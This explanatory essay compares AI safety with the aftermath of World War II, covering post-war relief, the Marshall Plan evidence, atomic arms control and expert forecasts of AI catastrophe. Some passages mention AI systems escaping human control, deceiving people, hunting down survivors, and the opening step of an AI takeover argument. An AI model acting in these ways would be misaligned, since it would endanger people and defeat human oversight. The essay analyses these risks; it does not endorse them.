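# Is AI safety the most important problem today? Comparing it with other great challenges, such as the aftermath of World War II

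## The claim that AI safety comes first, and what it can mean

AI safety is the research, policy and engineering work meant to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Such harms include losing control of AI systems and people using them to cause a catastrophe, for instance by designing a weapon. Some researchers, career advisers and company executives argue that this is the most important challenge society now faces. Others consider it very important but list it alongside nuclear war, pandemics or climate change, and some think the danger is imaginary.

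The claim that AI safety is the most important problem today is hard to assess without a comparison, and the aftermath of World War II is a good candidate. Between 1945 and the early 1950s, the world faced hunger, mass displacement, ruined economies, defeated states that needed governing, and the first nuclear weapons. Because those years are over, historians can quantify much of what the response cost and achieved. No standard text seems to rank AI safety against these problems, so anyone who wants the comparison has to make it themselves, starting with what the claim asserts.

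### The claim in its holders' words

80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* states the claim plainly. The organisation advises people on how to do good with their careers, and it calls the challenges of advanced AI "the most pressing problems facing humanity today". The article argues that AI could replace human labour in the most valuable fields, which could change society as deeply as farming or the steam engine did. This could take decades or less, especially if AI systems take over AI research and each generation builds a better one. The article argues that such rapid change would bring severe dangers, up to human extinction, and that few people work on them although the work could help.

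The wording is plural, and 80,000 Hours has in mind a cluster of problems: loss of control, small groups seizing power, easier access to bioweapons, war between great powers, and the treatment of AI systems whose welfare might matter. AI safety in the usual sense covers most of these, but not all. The organisation acknowledges that there is no scientific consensus on the risk and that many credible people put it lower than it does. It also admits that doubts about how fast AI will change the world make it harder to compare AI with a problem such as factory farming.

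People inside the AI companies have put the claim more starkly. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, a leading AI developer, after three years there and at its rival OpenAI working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. "No other human activity poses this level of danger," he wrote in a post quoted by NDTV. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* adds that he had been at Anthropic for only four months and left before any of his shares vested, so he had little to gain from promoting the company. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend), replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

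Taken literally, Coxon's sentence ranks AI above nuclear arsenals, which are also a human activity. It doesn't cover natural pandemics or asteroids, and it has no bearing on where a government should spend its money.

In January 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay on the risks of AI. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), a reporter at *Fortune*, described it as a warning that powerful AI may pose the most serious national security threat in a century, and remarked that Amodei had not specified which threat of a century ago he meant. In the essay, the line is part of a thought experiment. Amodei asks the reader to imagine 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appearing somewhere in the world around 2027 and working ten times faster than everybody else. He writes that a competent official reporting on this to a head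 of state would probably call it "the single most serious national security threat we've faced in a century", and perhaps the most serious ever.

So the superlative comes from an imagined official describing a hypothetical country. Amodei thinks there is a strong chance that AI of this kind will arrive within a few years, but he also writes that nothing in the essay is meant to convey "certainty or even likelihood", and he says humanity's odds are good if people act carefully. Still, the official ranks the new threat above World War II and the atomic bomb, since both fall within the century before 2026. This is the closest statement here to a direct comparison with the 1940s.

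In November 2026, Alexandr Wang, who runs AI at Meta, wrote, "Superintelligence is arriving," meaning AI far beyond the best human minds in nearly every field. He added that what humanity does over the next year will have great consequence. The passages that Common Dreams quoted are about timing and what the industry should do differently, and include no comparison with any other problem. Yassamin Ansari, a member of Congress, did make a comparison in her response, saying, "Our top priority in Congress must be to rein in frontier AI labs." The statistician Will Fithian pointed out that Wang had not offered to slow Meta down. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein denied that superintelligence is coming at all, and sees the risk in the people who control the technology.

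### One priority among several

Far more people have signed up to a weaker claim. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, published a one-sentence statement calling the reduction of extinction risk from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks", such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists. The word "alongside" leaves the ranking open, so people who put AI first and people who put it fifth can both sign. Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) went slightly further than the statement, as its headline placed the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War", but even it described AI as only "one of the world's most important problems".

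António Guterres, the Secretary-General of the United Nations, takes a similar position with a different list. At a press conference on 16 September 2026, he named "three existential threats": runaway AI, the climate crisis and deepening inequalities. He gave nearly half his remarks to AI, according to Global Issues' *AI, climate and conflicts top Guterres’s agenda ahead of General Assembly* (2026), which carried the UN's own news report. But the order of a spoken list is weak evidence that he now ranks AI first. At Davos in January 2025, he had put it after climate, as "the second area of existential concern" in the UN's published text. ABC News' *UN chief says power has polarized the world* (2026), from the week after the press conference, again puts climate first in its summary.

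"Existential" is also used more loosely here than in the literature on AI risk, where an existential catastrophe means human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of what humanity could have achieved. Even a famine that kills millions falls outside that definition if the survivors and their descendants can rebuild. Rafizadeh, in *Addressing Guterres’ triad of ‘existential threats’*, similarly asks whether each threat could permanently halt humanity's progress. Runaway AI could do so if the fears about it are sound. Deepening inequality is less likely to, unless it becomes impossible to reverse.

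### What writers on AI take from the years after 1945

People who worry about AI mostly cite the 1940s as a model to copy. In a Center for AI Safety release, the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, called for the kind of conversations nuclear scientists had before the atomic bomb existed, and for as much effort as the world later put into avoiding nuclear war. Guterres told the Security Council in September 2025 that nuclear arms control and aviation safety show governments can agree on rules for dangerous technology, Gov Business Journal reported. A year later, in a speech covered by ITWeb's *UN chief warns about ‘killer robots’ amid AI debate*, he pointed to the channels Cold War rivals set up to prevent misunderstanding and escalation, and said AI "demands the same clarity of purpose and sense of urgency".

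He does not always treat the post-war period as a good example. In a January 2026 speech, he criticized outdated international structures, saying that "1945 problem-solving will not solve 2026 problems" (Peoples Gazette, *UN chief Guterres warns of doom*, 2026). In all these cases, the post-war years are a source of institutions to imitate or replace. Only Amodei's imagined official considers whether the problems of those years were bigger or smaller than the problem of AI, and he settles the question in half a sentence.

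### Four meanings of "most important"

These speakers do not all mean the same thing by "most important." It can mean that a problem has the most at stake, is the most urgent, deserves the largest share of society's resources, or is the best use of the next dollar or the next career. An invented case shows how much a problem's ranking can depend on which meaning is used.

Suppose a country has an old dam above its capital and an outbreak of fever in its north. Engineers estimate a 10 percent chance that the dam will fail in the next thirty years, and a failure would kill a million people. A repair that removes the danger costs $10 billion, and parliament has already approved the full amount. The fever will kill 20,000 people this season unless health workers vaccinate the north within weeks. The vaccination campaign costs $100 million and is $20 million short.

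The dam ranks first by what is at stake. The usual way to compare a possible disaster with a certain one is by expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. For the dam that gives 0.1 × 1,000,000 + 0.9 × 0, or 100,000 expected deaths, against 20,000 for the fever. Coxon's remark about danger and the "scale" in the argument of 80,000 Hours both concern what is at stake. A modest probability of an enormous loss can outweigh a certain loss of ordinary size, which is why the organisation thinks people should prepare for a rapid transformation by AI even if the chance of one is only about 10 percent (an illustrative figure for the transformation, not for extinction). But the expected loss is proportional to the probability, and informed people's estimates of the risk from AI differ widely, whereas engineers can inspect a dam.

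Ranking the two problems by urgency, meaning the harm done by waiting, reverses the order. If the dam's risk is spread evenly over the thirty years, a year's delay means about 3,300 expected deaths, while a year's delay with the fever means all 20,000. Wang's post is a claim about urgency. So is 80,000 Hours' observation that about fifty years passed between the first scientific warnings about global warming and the Paris Agreement, and that institutions may have far less time to respond to AI. Global Issues reported that Guterres, in the press conference where he listed his three existential threats, also said that de-escalation in the Middle East "must be priority one, priority two and priority three". He was talking about that region, but even if he had meant the whole world, he would not have contradicted himself, because a war can be the most urgent problem without being the largest.

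If the country thinks $100,000 is a fair price for each expected death avoided, the dam ranks first again as the problem that deserves more of its money, at $10 billion against $100 million. This comparison uses total value, the difference made by all the work done on a problem compared with no work. Ansari's "top priority in Congress" is a claim about society's resources, in this case legislators' time. Amodei's remark that the best minds of civilisation should be working on his hypothetical country is also a claim about resources. Neither claim follows automatically from the size of the danger, because a problem might threaten everyone and still deserve a small budget if nobody knew how to spend a large one usefully.

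Now suppose a donor has $1,000 to give. The dam has all the money it can use, so the donor should give to the fever vaccination campaign, where each $5,000 saves a life if every dose does equal good. Marginal value is the difference that one more dollar or worker makes, given what is already being done. The dam repair has five times the total value of the vaccination campaign, but its marginal value is about zero.

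A careers adviser has to consider how much difference one more person would make, and 80,000 Hours uses "pressing" to cover both the size of a problem and how neglected it is. The organisation estimates that a few thousand people focus on the most important risks from AI. The Nature Conservancy, a single environmental charity, employs 3,000 to 4,000, and the World Health Organization more than 8,000. On this argument, each extra person therefore makes more difference in AI. If a hundred thousand people took up AI safety tomorrow and made no progress, AI could stop being the best choice for the next graduate even though it was as dangerous as before.

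### How a finished problem can serve as a yardstick

The aftermath of World War II cannot be the most important problem today if "most important" means most urgent or most deserving of the next dollar, because nobody can now help the hungry of 1947. It can still be a benchmark for scale and for share of resources, just as economists judge a recession by comparing it with the 1930s. The Marshall Plan, the American programme of aid for rebuilding Western Europe, had a budget, and it makes sense to ask whether AI safety deserves a larger or a smaller one.

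The comparison depends on whether one judges the postwar danger from 1946 or from today. An official in 1946 had to weigh the chances that Europe would not recover and that another war would come, this time with atomic bombs on both sides. A reader today knows that Western Europe recovered and that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. That knowledge makes the danger look smaller than it did then, and perhaps smaller than it was. Similarly, the engineers' 10 percent estimate could have been right even if the old dam had stood unrepaired for thirty years.

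People who agree about AI can read the same history differently. Hendrycks, in the Center for AI Safety release, says the world "has successfully cooperated" to reduce the risk of nuclear war. 80,000 Hours cites the many close calls with nuclear weapons as evidence that society makes mistakes. There was no nuclear war in the decades both describe, but that alone cannot show how much was due to skill and how much to luck.

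We don't yet know how AI will turn out, so a fair comparison of stakes sets AI as it looks now against the post-war crisis as it looked then. Hindsight is useful for finding out what the post-war response cost and whether it worked, but using it to compare stakes can bias the result in either direction. Comparing AI's worst imaginable outcome with a Europe that we know recovered overstates AI's relative importance, while comparing deaths that may never happen with people who did starve understates it.

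## What the aftermath of World War II demanded, and what the response achieved

World War II killed between 60 and 80 million people, most of them civilians. The range is wide largely because nobody kept a reliable count in China or in much of the Soviet Union. In *Postwar* (2005), the historian Tony Judt puts the death toll for Europe alone at about 36.5 million. Officials in 1946 had to keep the survivors alive and stop them from fighting again.

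### The damage in 1945

The war left tens of millions of people far from home. The Allied armies had to deal with roughly 11 million displaced people in Europe, including forced labourers, prisoners of war and survivors of the Nazi camps. Some 12 million Germans fled or were expelled from eastern Europe, and more than six million Japanese soldiers and settlers had to return from the empire Japan had lost.

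Food was short almost everywhere the armies had been. According to Judt, the official ration for an ordinary German in the American zone was 860 calories a day in June 1945, less than half what an adult needs. By most estimates, the Soviet famine of 1946 and 1947 killed at least a million people.

In 1945, Italy's output per person was 38 percent below its 1938 level and its industrial production was 66 percent below, according to *Reconstruction Aid, Public Infrastructure, and Economic Development* (Bianchi and Giorcelli, 2023). Between 80 and 90 percent of its industrial capacity had survived, but firms could not get raw materials or deliver their goods because the war had damaged 70 percent of the roads and left 45 percent of the railway system unusable. An economy in that state can recover quickly once transport is restored, which is one reason economists disagree about how much foreign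 aid mattered.

*Lessons from the Marshall Plan* (Eichengreen, 2010) reports that by 1947, industrial production in the countries that would receive Marshall Plan aid had already recovered to 87 percent of its pre-war level. Much of the remaining gap was in Germany, where industry in the three western occupation zones was producing about a third of what it had in 1938.

The atomic bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945 killed between about 110,000 and 210,000 people by the end of that year, a small fraction of the war's dead. They mattered for the aftermath because they showed how destructive the next war could be.

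### Relief, occupation and new institutions

The first large response began in November 1943, before the fighting ended, when 44 governments founded the United Nations Relief and Rehabilitation Administration (UNRRA) to feed, treat and resettle people in liberated countries. UNRRA asked members that had escaped invasion to give 1 percent of a year's national income, and later another 1 percent. It spent nearly $4 billion, most of it American. In Italy, it fed undernourished children, paid for medical care and helped refugees go home. It also gave firms about $110 million in raw materials (Martinez 2024, *It's not about the money*).

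UNRRA was only part of the early relief. The United States sent $13 billion in aid between July 1945 and the end of 1947, slightly more than it later spent on the Marshall Plan (Crafts 2011, *The Marshall Plan*). The gap was larger for Italy. Martinez finds that the country received less than half as much from the Marshall Plan as it had already received by the end of 1947. Counting only the Marshall Plan therefore leaves out at least half of American post-war aid.

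The victors also had to govern the countries they had defeated. Four powers divided Germany into zones but couldn't agree on a common government, and two German states emerged in 1949. The western one became a parliamentary democracy. In Japan, an American-led occupation lasted until April 1952, introduced a new constitution and made landlords sell most of their tenanted land to the people farming it. An American programme for occupied areas bought food, fuel and fertiliser for Germany from July 1946 to March 1950. Crafts notes that it overlapped with the Marshall Plan and that Germany got more from it than from the Plan. West Germany and Japan both became stable, rich and peaceful. Historians can't test how much of this the occupiers caused, and both countries had some experience of elections and parliaments before the war.

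Other institutions were meant to last longer. In July 1944, delegates from 44 countries met at Bretton Woods and designed the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. The Fund was to lend to countries short of foreign currency and oversee exchange rates, and the Bank was to finance reconstruction. Neither did much of the early rebuilding. The Bank made its first loan, $250 million to France, only in May 1947, and the main European currencies did not become freely convertible for trade until the end of 1958. In June 1945, 50 governments signed the United Nations charter, which gave five powers permanent seats and vetoes on the Security Council.

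### The Marshall Plan

George Marshall, the American Secretary of State, proposed the Marshall Plan, the best-known part of the response, in a speech at Harvard in June 1947. Europe was running a trade deficit of about $9 billion a year, could not borrow the dollars from private lenders, and needed imported food above all. The Congressional Research Service's *The Marshall Plan* describes the region as "despondent and nearly bankrupt".

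To receive aid, a European government requested American goods, and the United States shipped them. Local importers paid for the goods in their own currency, and the government put those payments into a "counterpart fund", which it could spend only with American approval. A shipment of wheat could therefore feed a city, and the lire or francs paid for it could then help fund a power station. Food, animal feed and fertiliser made up 26 percent of the aid, and machinery and vehicles 12 percent. France, Italy and West Germany spent most of their counterpart funds on production, while Britain used 97 percent of its funds to pay down the national debt.

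Crafts puts total Marshall Plan aid at $12.5 billion between 1948 and 1951, an average of a little over 1 percent of American national product a year. Bianchi and Giorcelli, who count until June 1952, give $130 billion in 2010 prices, or around 5 percent of American output in 1948. These percentages are consistent because the first is an annual average and the second compares several years of spending with one year's output. The aid equaled about 2 percent of the recipients' output a year, ranging from 0.4 percent in Sweden to 5.7 percent in Austria.

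This budget reflected more than Americans' concern for Europe's distress. Crafts reports the view that Congress would never have passed such a programme without the Cold War, and the communist coup in Czechoslovakia in February 1948 secured the large majority. Exporters and farmers wanted the orders. To win over the unions, the law required American ships and dockers. A problem of the same size might have received much less money if it had involved no rival power or domestic lobby.

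### What the aid achieved

Industrial production in the recipient countries rose 55 percent between 1947 and 1951, from 87 to 135 percent of the pre-war level, and two decades of fast growth followed. Early historians credited the Marshall Plan. In 1984 the economic historian Alan Milward argued that the recovery had been well under way before the first shipment of aid and that the aid was too small to have driven it. Comparing countries does little to support the earlier view, since West Germany grew fastest in those years with aid worth only about 1.5 percent of its output.

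Crafts illustrates reasoning like Milward's with growth accounting, a standard method that splits output growth into the parts due to capital, labour and efficiency. Suppose a country invested all its aid, raising investment by 2 percent of output. European economies had a capital stock worth about two years' output, so the stock would have grown 2 ÷ 2 = 1 percentage point faster each year. Economists usually assume that 1 percent more capital yields about 0.35 percent more output, so the aid could have added at most about 0.35 percentage points to annual growth through investment. Much of the aid went on food and fuel, so the true figure could be lower.

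In 1992, Barry Eichengreen and Marc Uzan used data to estimate the effect of Marshall Plan aid. According to Crafts's summary of their results, each dollar of aid raised investment by about 36 cents, but the added investment was unusually productive, so the average country grew 0.3 percentage points a year faster between 1948 and 1951. Over three years, that makes an economy about 1 percent larger than it would have been without the aid.

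Eichengreen nevertheless thinks the Plan mattered a great deal. He and Bradford DeLong argued in 1993 that it worked mainly by changing policy, and called it history's most successful structural adjustment programme, meaning aid given on condition that the recipient reforms its economy. Each recipient government signed a treaty committing it to stable finances and freer trade. The aid also made reform easier to accept. In France and Italy, workers and property owners were each holding out for the other side to bear the cost of ending inflation, and the aid reduced the loss for whichever side gave way first.

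Trade may have been the most important channel. European currencies were not convertible, so a country could not use its surplus with one neighbour to pay its debts to another. Trade between any two countries could therefore grow only as far as the weaker exporter could pay. The European Payments Union, which American aid backed from 1950, let members settle a single balance with the whole group. By 1958, trade within Europe was 2.3 times its 1950 level. Crafts cites an estimate that economic integration had raised European incomes by nearly 20 percent by the mid-1970s.

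How much of that 20 percent is due to the Marshall Plan depends on what Europe would have done without it, and Crafts gives reasons for caution. The dollar shortage was easing by the early 1950s, and countries other than Germany could increasingly have freed their trade anyway. Spain, left outside both the Plan and the Payments Union, opened up in 1959 with help from the International Monetary Fund and then grew almost 1 percentage point a year faster. Sweden's bargain between employers and unions, of the kind DeLong and Eichengreen credit with high investment, did not result from the Plan. The United States also had little leverage. It wanted moderate governments in France and Italy to survive, so it could hardly withhold their money, and it did not seriously try to stop Britain from nationalising its industries. Crafts thinks the Plan's indirect effects were probably larger than its direct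 ones, but finds it "hard to say what difference the Marshall Plan made" beyond being helpful.

Comparisons between countries can't settle the matter, because there are few countries and they differed in many ways besides aid. Bianchi and Giorcelli therefore compared provinces within Italy, using records of all 14,912 reconstruction projects that the Plan paid for there. Officials may have favoured poorer provinces, or more promising ones, so simply comparing provinces that received more and less money could mislead. To get around this, the two economists treated bombing as a roughly random influence on how much money each province received.

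After Italy surrendered in September 1943, Allied aircraft turned from industrial cities to the roads, railways and troop positions of the German army, so where the bombs fell depended on the fighting. Of 22 pre-war economic measures, only the number of tractors was clearly related to the tonnage dropped on a province. Provinces hit by 1,681 more tons of bombs later received, on average, 22 percent more in reconstruction grants. If bombing affected later growth only through the grants, comparing more and less heavily bombed provinces shows the effect of the grants.

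Provinces that received more money saw production of major crops rise by 10 to 20 percent more. For fruit that spoils quickly, the increase was threefold, while nuts, which keep for a long time, showed no clear effect. We would expect this pattern if better roads and railways were responsible. Farm employment fell by 21 percent as tractors replaced workers, and more small industrial firms opened. The gaps between provinces appeared only after the first projects were finished, close to ten years after the first bombing raids, so the bombing alone is unlikely to have caused them.

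This is strong evidence that the grants helped the places that got them. But comparing provinces can't show how much Italy as a whole gained, because the comparison leaves out anything that lifted every province equally. And if a workshop opened in a well-funded province instead of the one next door, the comparison would show a gain even though the country had none. Italy may also have been unusually well placed to benefit. Its road and rail reconstruction had hardly begun before 1948, and provinces with wrecked networks could add second tracks and extra lanes instead of repairing the old ones.

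The form of the aid also mattered, and the same budget could evidently produce very different results. Martinez compared the accounts of Italian firms that borrowed under three American schemes, all of which supplied modern machinery. Loans from the Export-Import Bank, which predated the Marshall Plan, raised profitability in the long run. The Plan's "lire" loans, which delivered on time and let firms adjust their orders, raised it considerably more. Its "dollar" loans came with strict rules and delays of up to a year, and firms that received only these gained nothing.

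### The failure to control the atomic bomb

Attempts to govern the most dangerous new technology, the atomic bomb, were less successful. In March 1946, the American government published a plan named after Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, and David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power agency. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that built the bomb, supplied many of the plan's ideas.

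Making fuel for a power station and making explosive for a bomb involve many of the same steps, so a country could go most of the way to a weapon without breaking any rule against weapons. Oppenheimer and his colleagues concluded that inspectors alone could not police national programmes. Their plan called for an international authority that would own the uranium mines and run every dangerous plant, leaving only harmless work to national governments. The authority's plants would be spread across many countries. A government that wanted a bomb would have to seize one openly, giving other countries perhaps a year's warning before it had a weapon.

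President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission in June 1946. Baruch added swift punishment for violators and insisted that no power could use its veto to escape it. The United States would give up its bombs only after the system of control was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning the weapons and destroying the existing ones before discussing control, and keeping the veto.

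Each proposal would have left the other side vulnerable while it was being carried out. Baruch's plan required the Soviet Union to open its territory to inspection and renounce the bomb while America still had one, whereas Gromyko's required America to disarm and then trust a closed state to keep its word. The commission approved the American plan at the end of December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not take effect without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

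Some of the scientists blamed Baruch, whose attack on the veto gave Moscow an easy reason to refuse. But Stalin had already ordered an all-out effort in August 1945 to build a bomb, and he might well have rejected the milder version too. The movement for world government, which many atomic scientists supported, faded in the same years. Meanwhile, strategists such as Bernard Brodie were working out the theory of deterrence, in which states keep the peace by threatening to retaliate. Dan Hendrycks credits the world with cooperating to reduce the risk of nuclear war, but those successes came later. Governments signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty only in 1968, after five countries had tested nuclear weapons.

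### Did the post-war order keep the peace?

The largest benefit anyone could claim for the post-war settlement is that it prevented a third world war. The United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other directly on a large scale, though American and Chinese troops did in Korea from 1950 to 1953. If the settlement prevented even one war as deadly as World War II, that would far outweigh any effect it had on economic growth.

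The historian John Lewis Gaddis gave the period its name in *The Long Peace* (1986). He attributed the peace to the division of the world between two powers that understood their positions, the fear of nuclear weapons, and satellites that let each side watch the other. He gave little credit to the planners of 1945, describing the result as a system that nobody had designed or expected to last. In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker gives more weight to trade, democracy, international organisations and a growing revulsion against war, and doubts that nuclear weapons were the main cause. The two writers agree that the peace was real but disagree about whether the institutions deserve the credit.

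Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb dispute that there is a trend to explain. In *On the Statistical Properties and Tail Risk of Violent Conflicts* (2016), they examined two thousand years of wars. A few enormous wars account for most of the deaths, and such wars are so rare and irregular that several decades without one are not unusual. They estimate that the true average death toll of a war is at least three times the average in the historical record, because the record is too short to include enough of the worst cases.

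Eighty years without another world war is only weak evidence that the post-war order reduced the risk. If wars on the scale of the two world wars broke out at random, once a century on average, the chance of seeing none in 80 years would be e^(−0.8), or about 45 percent. If the post-war order halved the risk, which would be immensely valuable, that chance would rise to e^(−0.4), or about 67 percent. The absence of such a war is therefore only about one and a half times as likely if the order halved the risk as if it did nothing. In *Trends and Fluctuations in the Severity of Interstate Wars* (2018), Aaron Clauset estimated that the peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years before it counted as a statistically significant change.

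The record is too short to prove either that the order worked or that it failed. Pinker replied to Taleb that he had never called another great war impossible and had discussed the same statistics himself. In *Only the Dead* (2019), the political scientist Bear Braumoeller measured how often states used force when they had the opportunity, and found no lasting decline before the end of the Cold War. He also did not find that wars had become less likely to escalate. But he argued that international orders reduce fighting among their members while making conflict between rival orders more likely. If so, the Western institutions could have helped keep France and Germany at peace while adding to the tension with Moscow.

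### What the yardstick can measure

Historians know fairly well what the war destroyed, and they know what the Marshall Plan cost to within about a billion dollars. The value of the postwar response is far less certain. The Plan made recipient countries about 1 percent richer by 1951 if it is credited only with its direct effect on growth, or closer to 20 percent richer by the mid-1970s if it is credited with all of Europe's later integration. Neither extreme is likely, and choosing between them depends on how Europe would have developed without the Plan, which nobody has observed. Preventing a third world war would be worth more than either gain, but historians can't tell from the record whether the postwar settlement did so.

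The effect of emergency food is easier to estimate, because people on 860 calories a day will starve if nothing more arrives, although some would have found food elsewhere. It is much harder to judge institutions meant to prevent a catastrophe, and the same is true of most AI safety work. If the coming decades pass without an AI disaster, people could still disagree about whether that work prevented one.

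## How likely an AI catastrophe is, beside other dangers

When officials planned relief in 1945, the railways were already in ruins and people were already hungry. Most of the harm that AI safety work aims to prevent has not happened and may never happen, so comparing the two problems requires an estimate of how likely that harm is.

Published estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe range from well under 1 percent to more than 20 percent. Some of that spread is real disagreement, but some exists because people are answering different questions. "Catastrophe" can mean a million deaths, the death of a tenth of humanity or human extinction, and the deadline can be 2030 or 2100. For comparison, World War II killed about 3 percent of the 2.3 billion people alive when it began.

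### Ord's table and the 2022 tournament

The best-known ranking comes from *The Precipice* (2020), by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. He estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe by about 2120 at 1 in 10 from AI, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, and 1 in 1,000 each from nuclear war and climate change. These are one scholar's judgments, and Ord himself calls AI "the most speculative case for a major risk in this book". Ben Garfinkel, who researches AI governance, quotes that line while discussing why such estimates vary so much.

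In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction, put similar questions to a larger group. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October with 169 participants. Eighty were specialists in fields such as AI, nuclear weapons and biology, and 89 were superforecasters, people with a proven record on short-range questions, according to the institute's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*. Participants refined their forecasts by arguing in teams and could win prizes for persuasive reasoning. Nobody can yet check a forecast for 2100, so the organisers rewarded them partly for predicting what other people in the tournament would say.

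In the tournament, a catastrophe meant more than 10 percent of all people dying within five years. World War II killed a far smaller share. Extinction meant fewer than 5,000 people left. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, compared the superforecasters' median answers with Ord's.

| Danger | Ord: existential catastrophe by 2120 | Superforecasters: extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters: catastrophe by 2100 |
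|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 0.38% | 2.13% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.074% | 4% |
| Engineered pathogens | 3.3% | 0.01% | 0.8% |
| Natural pathogens | 0.01% | 0.0018% | 1% |
| All causes | 16.7% | 1% | 9.05% |

The superforecasters ranked AI second among threats that might kill a tenth of humanity, and thought nuclear war almost twice as likely to do so. For human extinction, they ranked AI first and thought it five times as likely as nuclear war to cause it. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* offers a plausible reason for the difference. Some people in bunkers or on remote islands would survive almost any war or plague, but a hostile AI could seek them out.

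The specialists rated AI the most likely cause of both catastrophe and extinction. The 30 or so AI specialists gave a median of 12 percent for a catastrophe caused by AI and 3 percent for extinction, while the nuclear specialists gave 8 percent and 0.55 percent for their own subject. Both groups considered pathogens the least likely of these dangers to cause either outcome, although Ord had put the risk from engineered pandemics at more than thirty times the risk from nuclear war.

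The specialists were not a random sample of their professions. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed out that 42 percent of the specialists had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. Members of that movement have worried about AI for years. About half the specialists dropped out, and those who stayed may have been unusually willing to take existential risks seriously.

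### Newer surveys

In 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. It randomly gave them different versions of a question about the risk from AI. One version asked for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, another added a limit of 100 years, and another asked about humans failing to control advanced AI. The median answer to each version was 5 or 10 percent, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods. These researchers know the technology well, but most have no special training in forecasting disasters, and they answered a questionnaire instead of spending months on the problem.

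The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, it asked the panel for forecasts under different speeds of AI progress, using the tournament's definition of catastrophe. The median expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2 percent if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and at 10 percent if AI by then matches or beats the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) also reports that in the fast case the median expert puts the chance of a catastrophe from any cause at 15 percent and attributes about two-thirds of the total risk to AI, compared with roughly 30 percent in the slow case.

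To combine those conditional figures into one number, we need to know how likely each scenario is. In an earlier round, the average expert expected 23 percent of the panel to say in 2030 that AI most resembled the fast scenario, and 28 percent to say it most resembled the slow one. *Introducing LEAP*, the post that launched the panel, now makes clear that the 23 percent is a forecast of the panel's answers, after critics objected to the institute presenting it as a plain probability. If we treat these shares as rough probabilities anyway, the remaining 49 percent belongs to a middle scenario whose risk presumably lies between 2 and 10 percent. The overall chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is then between about 4 percent (0.23 × 10 + 0.77 × 2) and about 8 percent (0.72 × 10 + 0.28 × 2).

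The most alarming recent figures come from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study by a group at MIT and the University of Queensland. In late 2025, the group asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk over the next five years. The experts answered anonymously in three rounds and could revise their answers after seeing those of others. Assuming no new safety measures, they gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome by late 2030. The highest figure, 21.5 percent, was for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as designing weapons or deceiving people. Assuming cost-effective safety measures, the experts put that risk at 12 percent, MIT Sloan reports.

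But Saeri and colleagues set a much lower bar for catastrophe. They counted either a million deaths, less than a sixtieth of the toll of World War II, or a collapse of democracy. They also counted $100 billion in financial losses, less than the Marshall Plan cost in 2010 prices, even if nobody died. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) nevertheless described the result as a one-in-five chance of dangerous capabilities or mass harm "that could kill millions", while NDTV interpreted the same study as giving a 10 percent chance of catastrophe from AI as a whole.

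Even with the lower bar, the MIT figures look high. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would be at least 1 − 0.9^18, or 85 percent. The implied total is lower because the risks overlap. An AI-designed bioweapon, for example, could belong under more than one heading. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel put the chance of at least one AI-driven event that kills 50 people or costs $100 billion by 2031 at no more than one in four, barely above what the MIT experts gave to dangerous capabilities alone. Saeri and colleagues also report averages, which a few very high answers can pull up, while the institute reports medians. Saeri and colleagues warn that small changes in the definitions could move a risk across the 10 percent line, and that their numbers summarise beliefs, not measured frequencies.

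Prominent people sometimes give higher figures for worse outcomes. Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that a 10 percent chance of AI killing everyone, potentially within a decade, did not seem unreasonable. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance above 10 percent over the next decade, according to an AFP report in Prothom Alo's *Doomsday tech*. In the same report, Hussein Abbass, a computing professor at UNSW Canberra, called such percentages "absolutely unscientific".

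Whether the expected death toll of an AI catastrophe this century is higher than that of World War II depends on whose forecast is used. A tenth of today's population is about 820 million people. Multiplying that by the superforecasters' 2.13 percent gives a rough expected toll of at least 17 million deaths, well below the war's, while the AI specialists' 12 percent gives at least 98 million, well above it.

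### The argument for an AI takeover

People who give high estimates usually have a particular chain of events in mind. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith set it out in 2021 as six steps and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier steps had happened.

1. By 2070, it becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable and can make and carry out plans of their own (65 percent).
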